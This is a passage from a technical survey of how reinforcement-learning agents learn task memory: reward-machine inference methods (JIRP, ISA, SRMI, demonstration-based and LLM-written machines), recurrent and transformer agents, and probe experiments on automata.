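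The search for the smallest machine can't go on changing its answer forever. The true machine fits every stored episode, so the smallest one never has more states than the true one. Only finitely many machines of that size can produce the observed rewards, and each counterexample rules out the current one for good. JIRP therefore converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, provided that episodes are long enough. The paper's theorem requires a length of at least

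2^(|*M*| + 1) · (|*A*| + 1) − 1,

where |*M*| is the number of environment states and |*A*| the number of memory states in the true machine. For the corridor with two memory states, this is 191 steps. For an office with 108 cells, it is more than 10³³ steps even if the machine has only one state.

An argument that isn't in the paper shows that a much shorter length is enough. Suppose the true machine and the current one run side by side. At each step, the environment's state and the two machines' memory states form one of at most |*M*| · |*A*|² combinations. If the machines can give different rewards, the shortest route to a difference never repeats a combination, so it has at most that many steps. With 108 cells and four memory states, the limit is 1,728 steps.

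Finding the smallest machine is the NP-complete problem from Gold's theorem. JIRP solves it with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. For *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, JIRP writes a formula that can be made true exactly when some *k*-state machine fits the counterexamples. This becomes too slow for large problems, so the paper includes a faster search. It builds a tree with one state for every recorded beginning of an episode, then merges states as long as the result fits the counterexamples. The merged machine may not be the smallest, and JIRP then loses its guarantee.

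All three case studies used the faster search. In one, a car has to reach its destination, stopping for exactly one time step at each intersection on an ordinary road and not stopping on a priority road. JIRP found an optimal policy within 100,000 training steps, while two comparison methods still earned almost no reward after two million. One of these methods gave the agent a memory by adding a bit to the state for each label, recording whether that label had occurred, but such bits don't show whether the car has already broken a rule. On four office tasks, JIRP needed 150,000 steps, while the comparison methods reached 60% of the best reward within 200,000. On four crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like grid, JIRP needed 400,000 steps, while the others reached 50% within 600,000.

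JIRP can also keep part of its policy when the machine changes. It copies the learned action values from a memory state in the old machine to one in the new machine if both states produce the same rewards for every future label sequence.

### Subgoal automata

The way an episode ends can provide evidence beyond its rewards. ISA, the method in *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019), uses this evidence to learn a reward machine with one success state and one failure state. The machine gives a reward of 1 on reaching the success state and 0 otherwise. Each transition has a logical condition, such as "coffee and not office".

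In ISA, the environment reveals after each step whether the agent has reached the goal, hit a dead end or not yet finished, and the automaton's state must match. If the agent breaks a decoration and the automaton isn't in its failure state, the episode is a counterexample, although JIRP would receive only a reward of 0. An episode is also a counterexample if the automaton enters its success state before the task is finished, or if the episode satisfies the conditions for two different transitions at once, since the automaton must have only one next state.

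After each counterexample, a logic-based learning system finds an automaton with as few states as possible that fits all the counterexamples so far. ISA doesn't start this search until the agent has reached the goal once, so it doesn't help the agent get there the first time.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested ISA in 100 random versions of the office grid, with 20,000 episodes in each. The table shows the average number of counterexamples the learner needed for its final automaton.

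| Task | Successes | Dead ends | Unfinished episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| Deliver coffee and mail | 5.5 | 9.9 | 19.1 | 34.5 |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | 1.7 | 11.6 | 19.2 | 32.5 |

The number of successes roughly matches the number of different routes through the automaton. For example, coffee and mail can come in either order, while A, B, C and D allow only one. The agents learned about as quickly as agents with a handwritten automaton, mainly because most changes to the automaton came in the first episodes. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco and Law, 2020) reports a similar result for tasks with continuous states.

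These counts are low partly because the designer supplied the right detectors. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues removed the detectors that the coffee-and-mail task doesn't need, ISA needed 46% fewer counterexamples and computed its automata 92% faster. In these experiments, ISA searched only for automata without cycles, which excludes tasks such as patrolling a building repeatedly.

ISA can use a learned automaton to reward progress. If *d*(*u*) is the number of transitions from memory state *u* to success and |*U*| the number of states, let Φ(*u*) = |*U*| − *d*(*u*). Moving from *u* to *u*′ earns an extra

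γ Φ(*u*′) − Φ(*u*).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards of this form don't change which policies are optimal. The extra rewards made learning much faster in the office tasks.

### Choosing what to test

JIRP and ISA learn from whatever contradictions the agent happens to meet. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) directs the agent towards informative episodes by having it try to carry out the event sequences that Angluin's L* algorithm queries. A query about a walk that enters the coffee cell twice would expose the even-blanks rule, whereas JIRP depends on the agent taking such a walk by chance.

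Once L* has proposed a machine, any episode whose rewards differ from the machine's predictions is a counterexample, as in JIRP. The paper reports that this method learned faster than the recent methods it was compared with in the tested environments. The method assumes that the same sequence of states and actions always earns the same reward.

### When rewards are noisy

Suppose the reward for delivering a coffee varies between 0.9 and 1.1. The robot makes the same walk twice and earns 0.97, then 1.04. A reward machine outputs one number for each label sequence, so no machine of any size can fit both episodes. If the robot makes a detour on the second walk, the labels differ and a machine can fit both, but only if it is in a different memory state each time the robot reaches the desk. Every new route may then require another state, and the machine grows to fit the noise.

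*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) lets each transition output a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. The best policy depends only on the average rewards, so the paper's learning algorithm, SRMI, doesn't have to recover the full distributions. It does need a bound ε, known in advance, on how far a reward can be from its average. This bound might come from a sensor's stated accuracy. An episode contradicts the machine only if some reward differs from the predicted average by more than ε. With ε = 0.1, a two-state machine that predicts an average of 1 fits both deliveries.

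After a counterexample, SRMI first tries to correct the averages without changing the transitions. If it can't, it searches for the smallest machine that fits all stored counterexamples to within ε, then re-estimates each average from the recorded rewards.

SRMI can fail if the noise hides a difference in average reward. Corazza and colleagues therefore assume that any two reward distributions that fit inside the same interval of width 2ε have the same average. They expect many practical tasks to meet this condition, but an ordinary scoring error violates it. Suppose a scorer wrongly withholds the reward for one successful delivery in ten. Successful deliveries then earn either 0 or 1, so ε has to be 0.5. A one-state machine that predicts 0.5 at the desk is within 0.5 of every reward the robot can receive there, with or without coffee. Every episode is therefore consistent with this machine,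 so SRMI never adds the memory that the task needs.

Corazza and colleagues ran ten trials of each method on two tasks. In the mining task, the agent finds equipment, collects gold or platinum, and sells it at a fluctuating price. SRMI reached the best policy sooner than a method that replayed every counterexample 20 times and averaged the rewards. JIRP ran out of time while inferring ever larger machines. In the harvest task, the agent has to plant, water, harvest and sell in that order, and the reward depends on the condition of the crop. SRMI again found the best policy. The replay method got stuck because it needed five samples of the same trajectory, which rarely recurred by chance, and JIRP again ran out of time. Without the noise, all three methods did equally well on both tasks.

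### Demonstrations without rewards

A learner doesn't need rewards if it can observe an expert who already performs the task. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) give the learner the environment's transition probabilities, the labels, and the probability of each expert action after each possible history of labels. Only the expert knows the current memory state.

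In the corridor, an expert in cell 3 is more likely to go left before it has coffee and right afterwards. The location is the same, so the two histories must have led to different memory states. A SAT solver finds the smallest machine that puts the two histories in every such pair in different states, and a standard method for inferring rewards from behaviour then fills in the machine's outputs.

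The method assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Such an expert takes better actions more often but gives every action some probability, so its behaviour eventually covers every possible history. The learner can recover the true machine only up to "policy equivalence", which means that the learned machine and the true one would lead this kind of expert to act the same way in this environment.

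Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |*S*| · *u*ₘₐₓ² are enough for this, where |*S*| is the number of environment states and *u*ₘₐₓ the limit on memory states. They do so by running two machines side by side and cutting loops out of long histories. In one of their examples, a robot patrols four rooms in a grid of 16 cells. With a limit of four memory states, the bound is 256 steps, but six were enough. The solver found six machines, which differed only in the names of the three non-initial states.

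Another example shows that policy equivalence does not guarantee that a learned machine distinguishes success from failure. A robot must arrange blocks in configuration *a* and then *b* without passing through *d*. If it succeeds, it earns 1 on every later step. If it passes through *d*, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome its actions no longer matter, so the expert acts completely at random in both cases. With a limit of four memory states, more than 1,000 machines fitted the data. With a limit of three, the solver found one smaller machine, apart from renaming. That machine has to use the same memory state for both outcomes, so checking its final state would not reveal whether the robot had succeeded.

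Demonstrations reveal the memory the expert uses, which may differ from the memory the task needs. Murjani and Patel describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. An observer can infer from his choices that he remembers the last delivery, but can't tell whether lateness persists into the next period, because he never uses the route just after a late delivery.

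The guarantee also assumes exact action probabilities. Shehab and colleagues note that a learner could estimate them from demonstrations, but they leave open how many it would need and how estimation errors would affect the result.

### Learning the labels as well

Detectors are a supplied part of the memory, because a machine can distinguish two histories only if their labels differ. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* extends JIRP to cases where the agent is uncertain about the labelling function. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, from April 2026, starts without a labelling function. The learner sees only which states the expert visited and how it chose its actions, and a SAT solver searches for a grouping of states into labels and a machine that together explain the expert's behaviour. A history of length |*S*| · *u*ₘₐₓ² is again sufficient.

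In the patrol task, the solver recovered the machine and the grouping of cells from histories of nine steps. It found 36 solutions, one for each way of renaming the memory states and labels. The learner therefore groups the cells, but a person has to recognise which group is room A.

The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, and the nine-step data contained about 414 million pairs of histories that the machine had to separate. The learner can reduce this number by choosing which histories to ask the expert about. It first collects candidate machines that fit shorter histories. Then it looks for a pair of longer histories that reach the same memory state in about half the candidates and different states in the rest. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the learner can rule out every candidate in which they reach the same state. Identical behaviour rules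 out nothing, because the expert can act the same way in different memory states.

With these questions, the learner needed about 292,000 pairs, and the average running time fell from 7,186 to 3,545 seconds. When it compared 200 candidates at a time, it reached the correct solutions by a history length of 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials. A learner that asked about random pairs still had 378 candidates on average. The experiments used a grid of 16 cells, and the learned labelling function is a table with one entry per cell, so it can't label a camera image it hasn't seen before.

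Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train a neural network as the detector, so it can accept images. Their method learns from rewards rather than from an expert. The network gives a probability *p*ₜ(*j*) to each possible event *j* at step *t*. The memory *q*ₜ is a probability distribution over machine states, and the method updates it by

*q*ₜ = Σⱼ *p*ₜ(*j*) · *q*ₜ₋₁ *T*ⱼ,

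where *T*ⱼ is a table of transition probabilities for event *j*. Suppose the machine is certainly in "no coffee yet" and the network gives the coffee event a probability of 0.8. If coffee always changes the state and the other events never do, the new memory gives 0.2 to "no coffee yet" and 0.8 to "coffee collected". Another table turns this distribution into predicted rewards. Every step is differentiable, so ordinary neural-network training can adjust the detector, the transitions and the reward table together until the predictions match the recorded rewards.

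Dewidar and Umili tested the method on eight navigation tasks. Four required the agent to visit two or three items, sometimes in a set order. The other four required it to visit two items and avoid one or two others. Each task had a version in which the agent saw its coordinates and one in which it saw an image of the grid. They compared the method with an agent that used an LSTM and the same policy-learning algorithm, A2C.

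Dewidar and Umili plot the training rewards from five runs of each method but give no numerical scores. The curves are generally higher for the neural reward machine, especially in the tasks with items to avoid. They suggest that the immediate penalties in those tasks make learning easier. Limits of five and 30 memory states gave nearly the same rewards. The designer still supplied the correct number of events, five, which Dewidar and Umili acknowledge is unrealistic for many applications. They also don't report whether the learned events and transitions match the true ones, so the results are stronger evidence that the memory helps the policy than that it gives a readable description of the task.

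### Machines written by a language model

A designer can also have a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as a language model, generate the reward machine. *ARM-FM* (2025) does this from a written task description and an image of the environment. For a task with locked doors, the machine rewards the agent for intermediate steps such as collecting a key and opening a door. Each memory state has a verbal description, and the policy receives the current state's description in numerical form. This lets the policy reuse a skill when another task has a state with a similar description.

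The foundation model then supplies the task memory, although the designer still supplies the description and the model has to guess whatever it leaves out. The other methods get their information from different places:

| Method | Events and detectors | Rewards | Limit on memory states | Queries or demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIRP | From the designer | Observed, without noise | None | None |
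| Subgoal automata (ISA) | From the designer | Observed, with the type of ending | None | None |
| Active inference with L* | From the designer | Observed, without noise | None | The agent tries out chosen event sequences |
| Stochastic reward machines (SRMI) | From the designer | Observed, with a known noise bound | None | None |
| Inference from an expert's policy | From the designer | Inferred | From the designer | Expert's action probabilities |
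| Inference from raw trajectories | Inferred | Inferred | From the designer | Expert's action probabilities, for chosen histories if needed |
| Neural reward machines | Learned, but the designer sets the number of events | Observed | From the designer | None |
| Machine from a foundation model | The foundation model chooses the events | Produced by the machine | None | Task description and image |

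For all the other methods, rewards or expert behaviour from outside the machine can contradict it. When a foundation model writes the machine and the machine is the only source of reward, the agent's rewards always agree with it, even if it is wrong. If the model leaves out the coffee and writes a machine that gives a reward of 1 for any arrival at the desk, JIRP's test finds no counterexample. To catch the error, someone has to read the machine, watch the robot, or compare the rewards with a separate measure of success. A person can read a machine with a few states, but the transitions alone don't show whether the detectors work.

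Rewards for intermediate steps can also introduce errors. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 0.2 every time the robot enters the coffee cell, not just the first time, and 1 for the delivery. At γ = 0.9, a robot that has just collected a coffee can deliver it for a discounted reward of 0.9³, or about 0.73. If it steps back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever, it gets 0.18 / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.95, so it never makes the delivery. ISA's progress rewards don't create this incentive, because a robot can't keep collecting them while it stays in the same memory state. They wouldn't help with the machine that left out the coffee, because the robot would be making progress towards the wrong goal.

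## Recurrent and transformer agents that must form their own memory

The methods in the last two sections store the past in an explicit machine, and a designer usually supplies the events it reads. A recurrent agent starts with neither the machine nor the events. It has a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and a rule for updating them, and training has to turn these into a useful memory.

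Write *h*ₜ for the hidden vector after step *t*, and *x*ₜ for the input, which contains the latest observation and often the previous action and reward. The simplest recurrent network computes

*h*ₜ = tanh(*W* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *U* *x*ₜ + *b*),

where training adjusts the weights *W*, *U* and *b*, and the function tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1. Another part of the network reads *h*ₜ and chooses the action.

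In the coffee corridor, the robot needs only one hidden number to remember that it has a coffee. Let *h*ₜ = tanh(*w* *h*ₜ₋₁ + 2*c*ₜ), where *c*ₜ is 1 in the cell with the coffee machine and 0 elsewhere. The hidden number *h* starts at 0 and jumps to 0.96 when the robot reaches the machine. If *w* is 2, *h* stays near 0.96 for the rest of the episode, so the robot can always tell that it has a coffee. If *w* is 0.5, *h* falls to 0.45, 0.22 and 0.11 over the next three steps and is soon close to 0.

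Training has to find a weight like 2 from rewards alone. Backpropagation through time calculates how each earlier update affected a later error and adjusts the weights accordingly. Each step back multiplies the effect by a derivative, which is at most 0.5 when *w* is 0.5. After 20 steps the product is below one millionth, so the agent gets almost no signal that storing the coffee would have helped. Gates in two widely used designs, the LSTM and the simpler GRU, can carry a value forward almost unchanged, which slows this decay. To save computing time, many agents also limit the calculation to a fixed number of steps, so they get no direct signal about anything earlier.

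Bram Bakker combined an LSTM with reinforcement learning in 2001. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone applied the idea to deep networks that play Atari games and tested their agent on games whose screen went blank at random.

### What careful tuning changes

Many later papers used recurrent agents as a baseline and reported poor results for them, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did in the cookie domain. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) argue that weak implementations explain much of this record. Their tuned recurrent agent did at least as well as specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments taken from the papers that had proposed those methods. On two tasks with delayed rewards, it needed about one-hundredth as many samples as the specialised method.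 One of these tasks, Key-to-Door, resembles the coffee errand because the agent has to pick up a key early in the episode to open a door at the end.

Small design decisions had large effects. An agent that used one recurrent network for both its policy and its value estimates failed to learn two simple tasks that an agent with separate networks could learn. On a simulated four-legged robot with hidden velocities, changing the learning algorithm raised the score from 311 to 2,124. On a walking robot with hidden positions, shortening the training sequences from 64 steps to 5 more than doubled the score, but longer sequences helped on other tasks.

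Ni and colleagues picked the best settings for each benchmark after seeing the results on it. The comparison therefore shows how well a recurrent agent can perform with tuning, not how well it would perform on a new task with settings fixed in advance. They didn't test the cookie domain, so it is unclear whether a tuned agent would solve it.

### Remembering an event and crediting an action

Eight of those 21 environments hide only a robot's positions or its velocities, which the agent can work out from a few recent observations, so success there is weak evidence of long memory. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines two lengths to specify a task's demands.

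A task's reward memory length is the smallest *n* for which the last *n* observations predict the current reward as well as the full history does. Its transition memory length is the same quantity for the next observation. Some optimal policy provably needs a memory no longer than the larger of the two. The credit assignment length is the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more than the alternatives.

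In the coffee corridor, going left from the start is rewarded only when the coffee arrives, so the credit assignment length is six. The reward memory length is limited only by the length of the episode, because the robot may wander on its way back to the desk. But a robot that never wanders can choose each move from its last two cells. It starts by going left, turns round at cell 1 and otherwise keeps going the same way. The scorer therefore needs a long memory even though the agent can do without one, a pattern Ni and colleagues also find in Key-to-Door.

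They tested memory and credit assignment separately with a T-shaped maze, a long corridor that ends in a choice between two goals. In the passive version, the agent sees a cue at the start that identifies the correct goal, and it must remember the cue until it chooses. The credit assignment length is only one, because the agent is penalized immediately for falling behind pace in the corridor and rewarded immediately for the correct final choice. In the active version, the cue is one step to the left of the start. Going to see it increases the reward only at the last step, so the memory length and the credit assignment length both equal the length of the episode.

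LSTMs compress the past into one vector, while transformers keep a window of past inputs and learn which of them to use at each step. Transformers solved the passive maze at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. From 250 steps on, LSTMs scored worse than an agent that guesses the goal. In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps.

The active maze is hard because learning to fetch the cue and learning to use it depend on each other. An agent that guesses at the junction has a 50% chance of success whether or not it has fetched the cue, so it has no reason to fetch it, and it can't learn to use a cue it never fetches. Access to every past observation doesn't solve this. Transformers did have an advantage over LSTMs at credit assignment lengths of around 100, and a second layer increased it, but four layers were no better than two.

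The 1,500-step figure applies to one clean cue with two possible values. In a version with images, the agent had to remember a colour while collecting apples, and both kinds of agent stayed close to the one-in-three success rate of guessing once the memory length exceeded 120. On most robot tasks with hidden positions or velocities, transformers needed more data than LSTMs.

### Hand-built summaries

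A designer can also give the agent a summary and leave the network to learn how to use it. Tao and colleagues test a decaying trace, which they update by

*M*ₜ = *d* · *M*ₜ₋₁ + *g*(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *d* is a number below 1 and *g* picks out what to record. If *g* is 1 in the coffee cell and *d* is 0.9, a coffee from four steps ago gives a trace of 0.66, and one from 20 steps ago gives 0.12. Four stacked observations would have lost the later record completely. The trace reaches further back but blends events together, so a single number can't show whether the robot made one recent visit or several older ones.

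Tao and colleagues used traces in two fishing tasks, in which a boat collects fish from nets that refill at random times and sees only the area around it. The trace recorded how recently the boat had seen each part of the map. An agent with the trace matched an LSTM agent in the calmer task and did slightly better in the one with faster-changing currents. An LSTM that also received the trace did much better than either in both tasks, over 30 runs. Tao and colleagues point out that an LSTM can compute such a trace itself. The benefit of supplying the trace therefore suggests that training had failed to find a memory the network could already represent.

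They also tested a particle filter, which approximates the belief state with a set of weighted guesses about the hidden state. The agent learned faster with the filter than with an LSTM and reached higher returns in two navigation tasks. But the filter used the environment's transition and observation probabilities, which the LSTM agent did not have.

### A sign that memory is missing

A designer who builds a trace has to know what is worth recording. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that uses only the agent's own estimates of future reward.

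In Monte Carlo estimation, an agent estimates the value of an observation by averaging the total rewards that followed it. In one-step temporal difference learning, it adds the next reward to its estimate for the next observation. This assumes that the next observation contains everything relevant about the past. A parameter λ blends the two methods, from λ = 0 for one-step temporal difference learning to λ = 1 for Monte Carlo. The λ-discrepancy is the size of the difference between the estimates at two settings of λ.

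Suppose an agent sees blue or red with equal probability, then reaches a junction that looks the same in both cases. Going up earns a reward of 1 after blue, going down earns 1 after red, and the wrong choice earns 0. The agent has no memory and goes up with probability 0.8. Averaging total rewards gives blue a value of 0.8 and red a value of 0.2. The one-step method values the junction at 0.5, the average of the two cases, and gives both colours that value, so the two methods' estimates differ by 0.3 for each colour. If the agent stores the colour, the junction becomes two situations worth 0.8 and 0.2, and both methods give the same values.

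The difference also disappears if the agent goes up exactly half the time, since both colours are then worth 0.5 under either method. Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy without memory produces a discrepancy, almost all of them do, so such cases are exceptional. If each observation identifies the hidden state, the discrepancy is zero for every policy.

A discrepancy of zero doesn't prove that the agent has enough memory. In the Parity Check task, the agent sees two colours in turn, and the right action depends on whether they belong to the same family. Each colour is equally likely to be part of a match or a mismatch, so every observation has an expected return of zero and the two methods always agree. Almost any randomly chosen one-bit memory breaks this symmetry and produces a discrepancy, which the agent can then reduce by adjusting the memory.

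The test also depends on the reward. Before the coffee robot's first delivery, every estimate is 0, so the test cannot show that memory is missing. It also cannot reveal memory that the designer left out of the reward. For example, if the scorer rewards any arrival at the desk, the discrepancy is zero.

Allen and colleagues also used the discrepancy in training, giving a recurrent agent two value estimates with different settings of λ and penalising the difference between them. In four large tasks, with 30 runs each, this agent learned faster and ended with higher scores than the same agent with one estimate and no penalty. In one task, which requires finding and collecting good rocks, the agent without the penalty learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved. The theorems cover only value estimates that have converged, so the evidence that the penalty helps during training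 comes from these experiments.

### Testing the reward and the memory separately

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 are designed to isolate the memory problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* that a longer or larger task can be harder even for an agent that already knows the right belief state, so a lower score may have nothing to do with memory. They describe ways to change the memory demand while keeping either the underlying belief problem or the best policy fixed.

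They describe a task's memory demand by a set of past steps that is enough to predict the next state and reward. For a robot that has collected a coffee, the visit to the machine and the current step are enough, however far apart they are. Such a set shows when the relevant events happened, but not how much the agent has to store. For example, every symbol in a sequence affects whether it contains an even number of 1s, but the agent can store the answer in one bit.

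*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, July 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, studies tasks where the agent has to update its memory at every step. It uses finite automata whose true state the experimenter always knows. At each step, a new symbol moves the automaton to its next state. The agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent sees the symbols, whether it is in control, and the time remaining, but not the state. It earns 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The past symbols determine the current state, so an agent with the right memory can know it exactly.

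Because the automaton is known, the best achievable result can be calculated exactly. Let *V*(*q*, *r*) be the best probability of success from state *q* with *r* steps left, δ(*q*, *a*) the state that follows symbol *a*, and *c* the probability that the agent is in control. *V*(*q*, 0) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest, and

*V*(*q*, *r*) = *c* · maxₐ *V*(δ(*q*, *a*), *r* − 1) + (1 − *c*) · averageₐ *V*(δ(*q*, *a*), *r* − 1).

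In the parity task, the automaton accepts if the number of 1s is even. On the last step, an agent in control can always make the total even, while a random symbol does so half the time. The best chance of success is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, whether the count before that step is even or odd. Earlier steps can't improve on this, so 0.75 is the best result at any length. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.67 of the best. The scores below are fractions of the best achievable result.

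To test what the network has stored, Allchin then trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the true state from the policy's activations. The probe's accuracy counts only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. In a separate capacity test, Allchin trains the same kind of network to predict the state directly, with the correct answers supplied. If that network succeeds but the probe fails on the reward-trained network, the reward-trained network could have stored the state but didn't learn to.

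A GRU passed the capacity test with an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. When trained with A2C, a fairly weak reward-learning algorithm, the same network scored 0.66 on parity, against 0.67 for random play, and the probe's accuracy stayed at chance. Five times as much training made no difference. On a task with three states, however, the longer training raised the score from 0.51 to 0.95, and the probe could decode the state.

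A stronger algorithm, PPO, reached about 0.8 on parity and recovered part of the state. When Allchin added rewards for progress, calculated from the exact optimum, the probe's margin over the most common guess rose further to 0.30, about the same as for an agent also trained to predict the true state (0.28). This is good evidence that the network was large enough and that its learning signal was the problem. But only someone who already knows the automaton can calculate those extra rewards.

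### Automata that never merge two histories

Allchin then varied the size of the memory, using a family of tasks in which the symbols spell out a binary number and the automaton accepts if the number is divisible by *k*. The memory is the remainder *q*, and reading a bit *b* changes it to the remainder of 2*q* + *b*. Networks trained with the correct answers tracked this remainder perfectly for every *k*.

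| *k* | Score with PPO | Share of the state recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The last column is the probe's margin after ordinary PPO divided by its margin after PPO with the extra state-prediction objective. This ratio doesn't fall smoothly, and each row averages only five runs, but at *k* = 11 it is less than a third. With the extra objective, the average score was at least 0.89 for every *k*.

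For *k* = 2, the remainder is just the last bit, which agents learn far more easily than parity. Both tasks have two memory states, so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. In the last-bit automaton, each symbol leads to the same state regardless of the previous one. In parity, a 0 leaves both states unchanged and a 1 swaps them. This makes parity a permutation automaton, which means that every symbol takes different states to different states. If an agent misses a 1 in the last-bit task, the next symbol corrects its memory, but in parity its memory stays wrong until it makes another mistake.

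Allchin tested whether this property predicts failure on 153 new random automata with three to seven states, training five agents on each. The capacity test confirmed that the network could represent the automata's states. An automaton counted as "state not recovered" if the probe, on average, closed less than half of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common state and perfect accuracy.

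| Automata | Total | State not recovered | State recovered, low score | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The pattern doesn't depend on setting the cut-off at one half. As Allchin moved it from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of permutation automata that failed ranged from 75% to 87%. When the probe used random sequences instead of the agent's own episodes, 90% failed. Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata, so the figures don't show how common such failures would be in an ordinary collection of tasks.

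Other automata can also be hard, and 20 of the 50 were. The combination lock is an extreme example, even though its automaton merges histories by sending every wrong choice to the same failed state.

Allchin also extracted automata from real rules and records. The checksum rule for EAN product barcodes gave a permutation automaton with 20 states, and the probe stayed at chance. Seven records of business and medical processes gave automata that merge histories, and agents learned all of them. The coffee task also merges histories, since the coffee event leads to "coffee collected" from either memory state. These results are encouraging evidence about everyday workflows, but the evidence is weak because Allchin chose the checksums as likely to be hard and warns that the process automata are approximations.

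### Why early choices get little credit

In the parity task, a single random symbol after an agent's choice makes even and odd equally likely at the end, unless the agent reacts to that symbol. If the agent does not react to random symbols, a choice made with *s* steps still to come affects the expected reward only if the agent controls all of them, which has probability 0.5ˢ. With 16 steps to come, that is one in 65,536.

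Allchin extends this to other permutation automata. Let |*Q*| be the number of states and *B* a limit on how strongly the policy's log-probabilities respond to its weights. The number σ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. The average learning signal for the early choice is then at most

*B* √|*Q*| · (*c* + (1 − *c*)σ)ˢ.

For parity, σ is 0. For the counter with *k* = 5, it is about 0.81, so the bound is multiplied by about 0.9 at each step and falls to 5% of its initial size after 30 steps. If an automaton has an accepting state that it can never leave, the benefit of reaching that state doesn't fade.

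The bound applies to permutation automata in which random symbols gradually erase differences in value, so σ must be below 1. Control must be given to the agent at random, independently at each step. The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's later choices don't react to the early choice or to the symbols that follow it. An untrained policy that ignores its history meets this condition, but a trained one may not.

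An agent can escape the bound if, on each of its turns, it emits a 1 when the environment has produced an odd number of 1s since its last turn, and a 0 otherwise. The total is then even after each of its turns, and the agent achieves the best possible score. This strategy needs only one bit of memory, which the agent can reset after every turn. The bound therefore shows how little an agent can learn from its early choices before it finds such a strategy, not that parity is unlearnable. Allchin presents the bound as a possible explanation and doesn't claim to have shown that the trained agents met its assumptions.

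The bound doesn't cover the final choice, which has a different problem. Its reward comes at once, but while the agent's earlier choices are still random, a memory that misses a single symbol predicts the parity no better than chance. An almost correct memory therefore brings no extra reward, so training has no gradual improvement to follow. The credit argument also leaves the failures on the 20 other automata mostly unexplained, because early choices generally kept their influence there.

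### Failing to store the state and failing to use it

One concern for AI safety is that an agent could earn high rewards through a shortcut, without representing the task it was meant to learn. This was rare in Allchin's random automata. Across the 106 where the probe failed, the median score was 0.48 and only two scores reached 0.85. Most of the agents that didn't learn the state also did badly, so anyone who knew the best achievable score could have spotted the problem from their rewards.

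An agent can also store the state and still act badly. On a task that accepts sequences ending in 1000, the probe read the state well, but the agent scored only 0.41. The agent on the barcode task also scored low, but there the probe found no stored state. The rewards look similar, but the first agent needs a better policy and the second needs a better memory.

For the counter with *k* = 5, Allchin improved the agent's memory by changing the observations. At every step, the agent saw an extra symbol that identified the true state with probability 0.1 and was otherwise random. If each of the five states has its own symbol, the correct one appears 28% of the time and each of the others 18%. The average score rose from 0.50 to 0.90. Adding an objective to predict the extra symbol before seeing it raised the score to 0.93, and the state became about as readable as when the agent trained on the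 true state. On sequences much longer than those in training, this objective raised the score from 0.61 to 0.80. The prediction objective needs no labels, but the environment has to reveal something about the state, and most of the improvement came from those extra observations.

A policy may not use the state even if a linear probe can read it from the activations. Allchin tested this on a task whose automaton accepts sequences ending in 101, by changing the activations as if the automaton were in a different state. Across five trained agents, this produced the action appropriate to the new state in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random changes of the same size. Two of the five agents responded no more than they did to random changes.

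A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either, since the network may store it in a form that a linear classifier can't read. A small neural network probe still failed on 103 of the 106 automata, so this explanation is unlikely for most of them. The result also depends on the test sequences. The parity strategy with the resetting bit would pass a probe on its own episodes, where the bit always equals the true parity. On random sequences, the bit would not always match the parity, and the probe would fail.

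### Transformers and running updates

Recalling an old observation is a different task from updating a state with every new symbol. The transformers in the maze experiments could retrieve a cue from 1,500 steps earlier. In Allchin's capacity test, a transformer trained with the correct answers was about at chance on parity, with an accuracy of 0.54, when sequences were longer than those in training. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Ni and colleagues trained and tested their agents at the same length.

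A recurrent network applies the same update to each symbol, so a correct update works at any length. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. It could find the parity of 128 symbols by combining them in pairs, then combining the results, for seven rounds in total, but a procedure learned for 32 symbols may not extend to 128. Allchin cites *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023), which shows that transformers with few layers can simulate any finite automaton but learn brittle shortcuts. An LSTM stayed at 100% on the same permutation automata.

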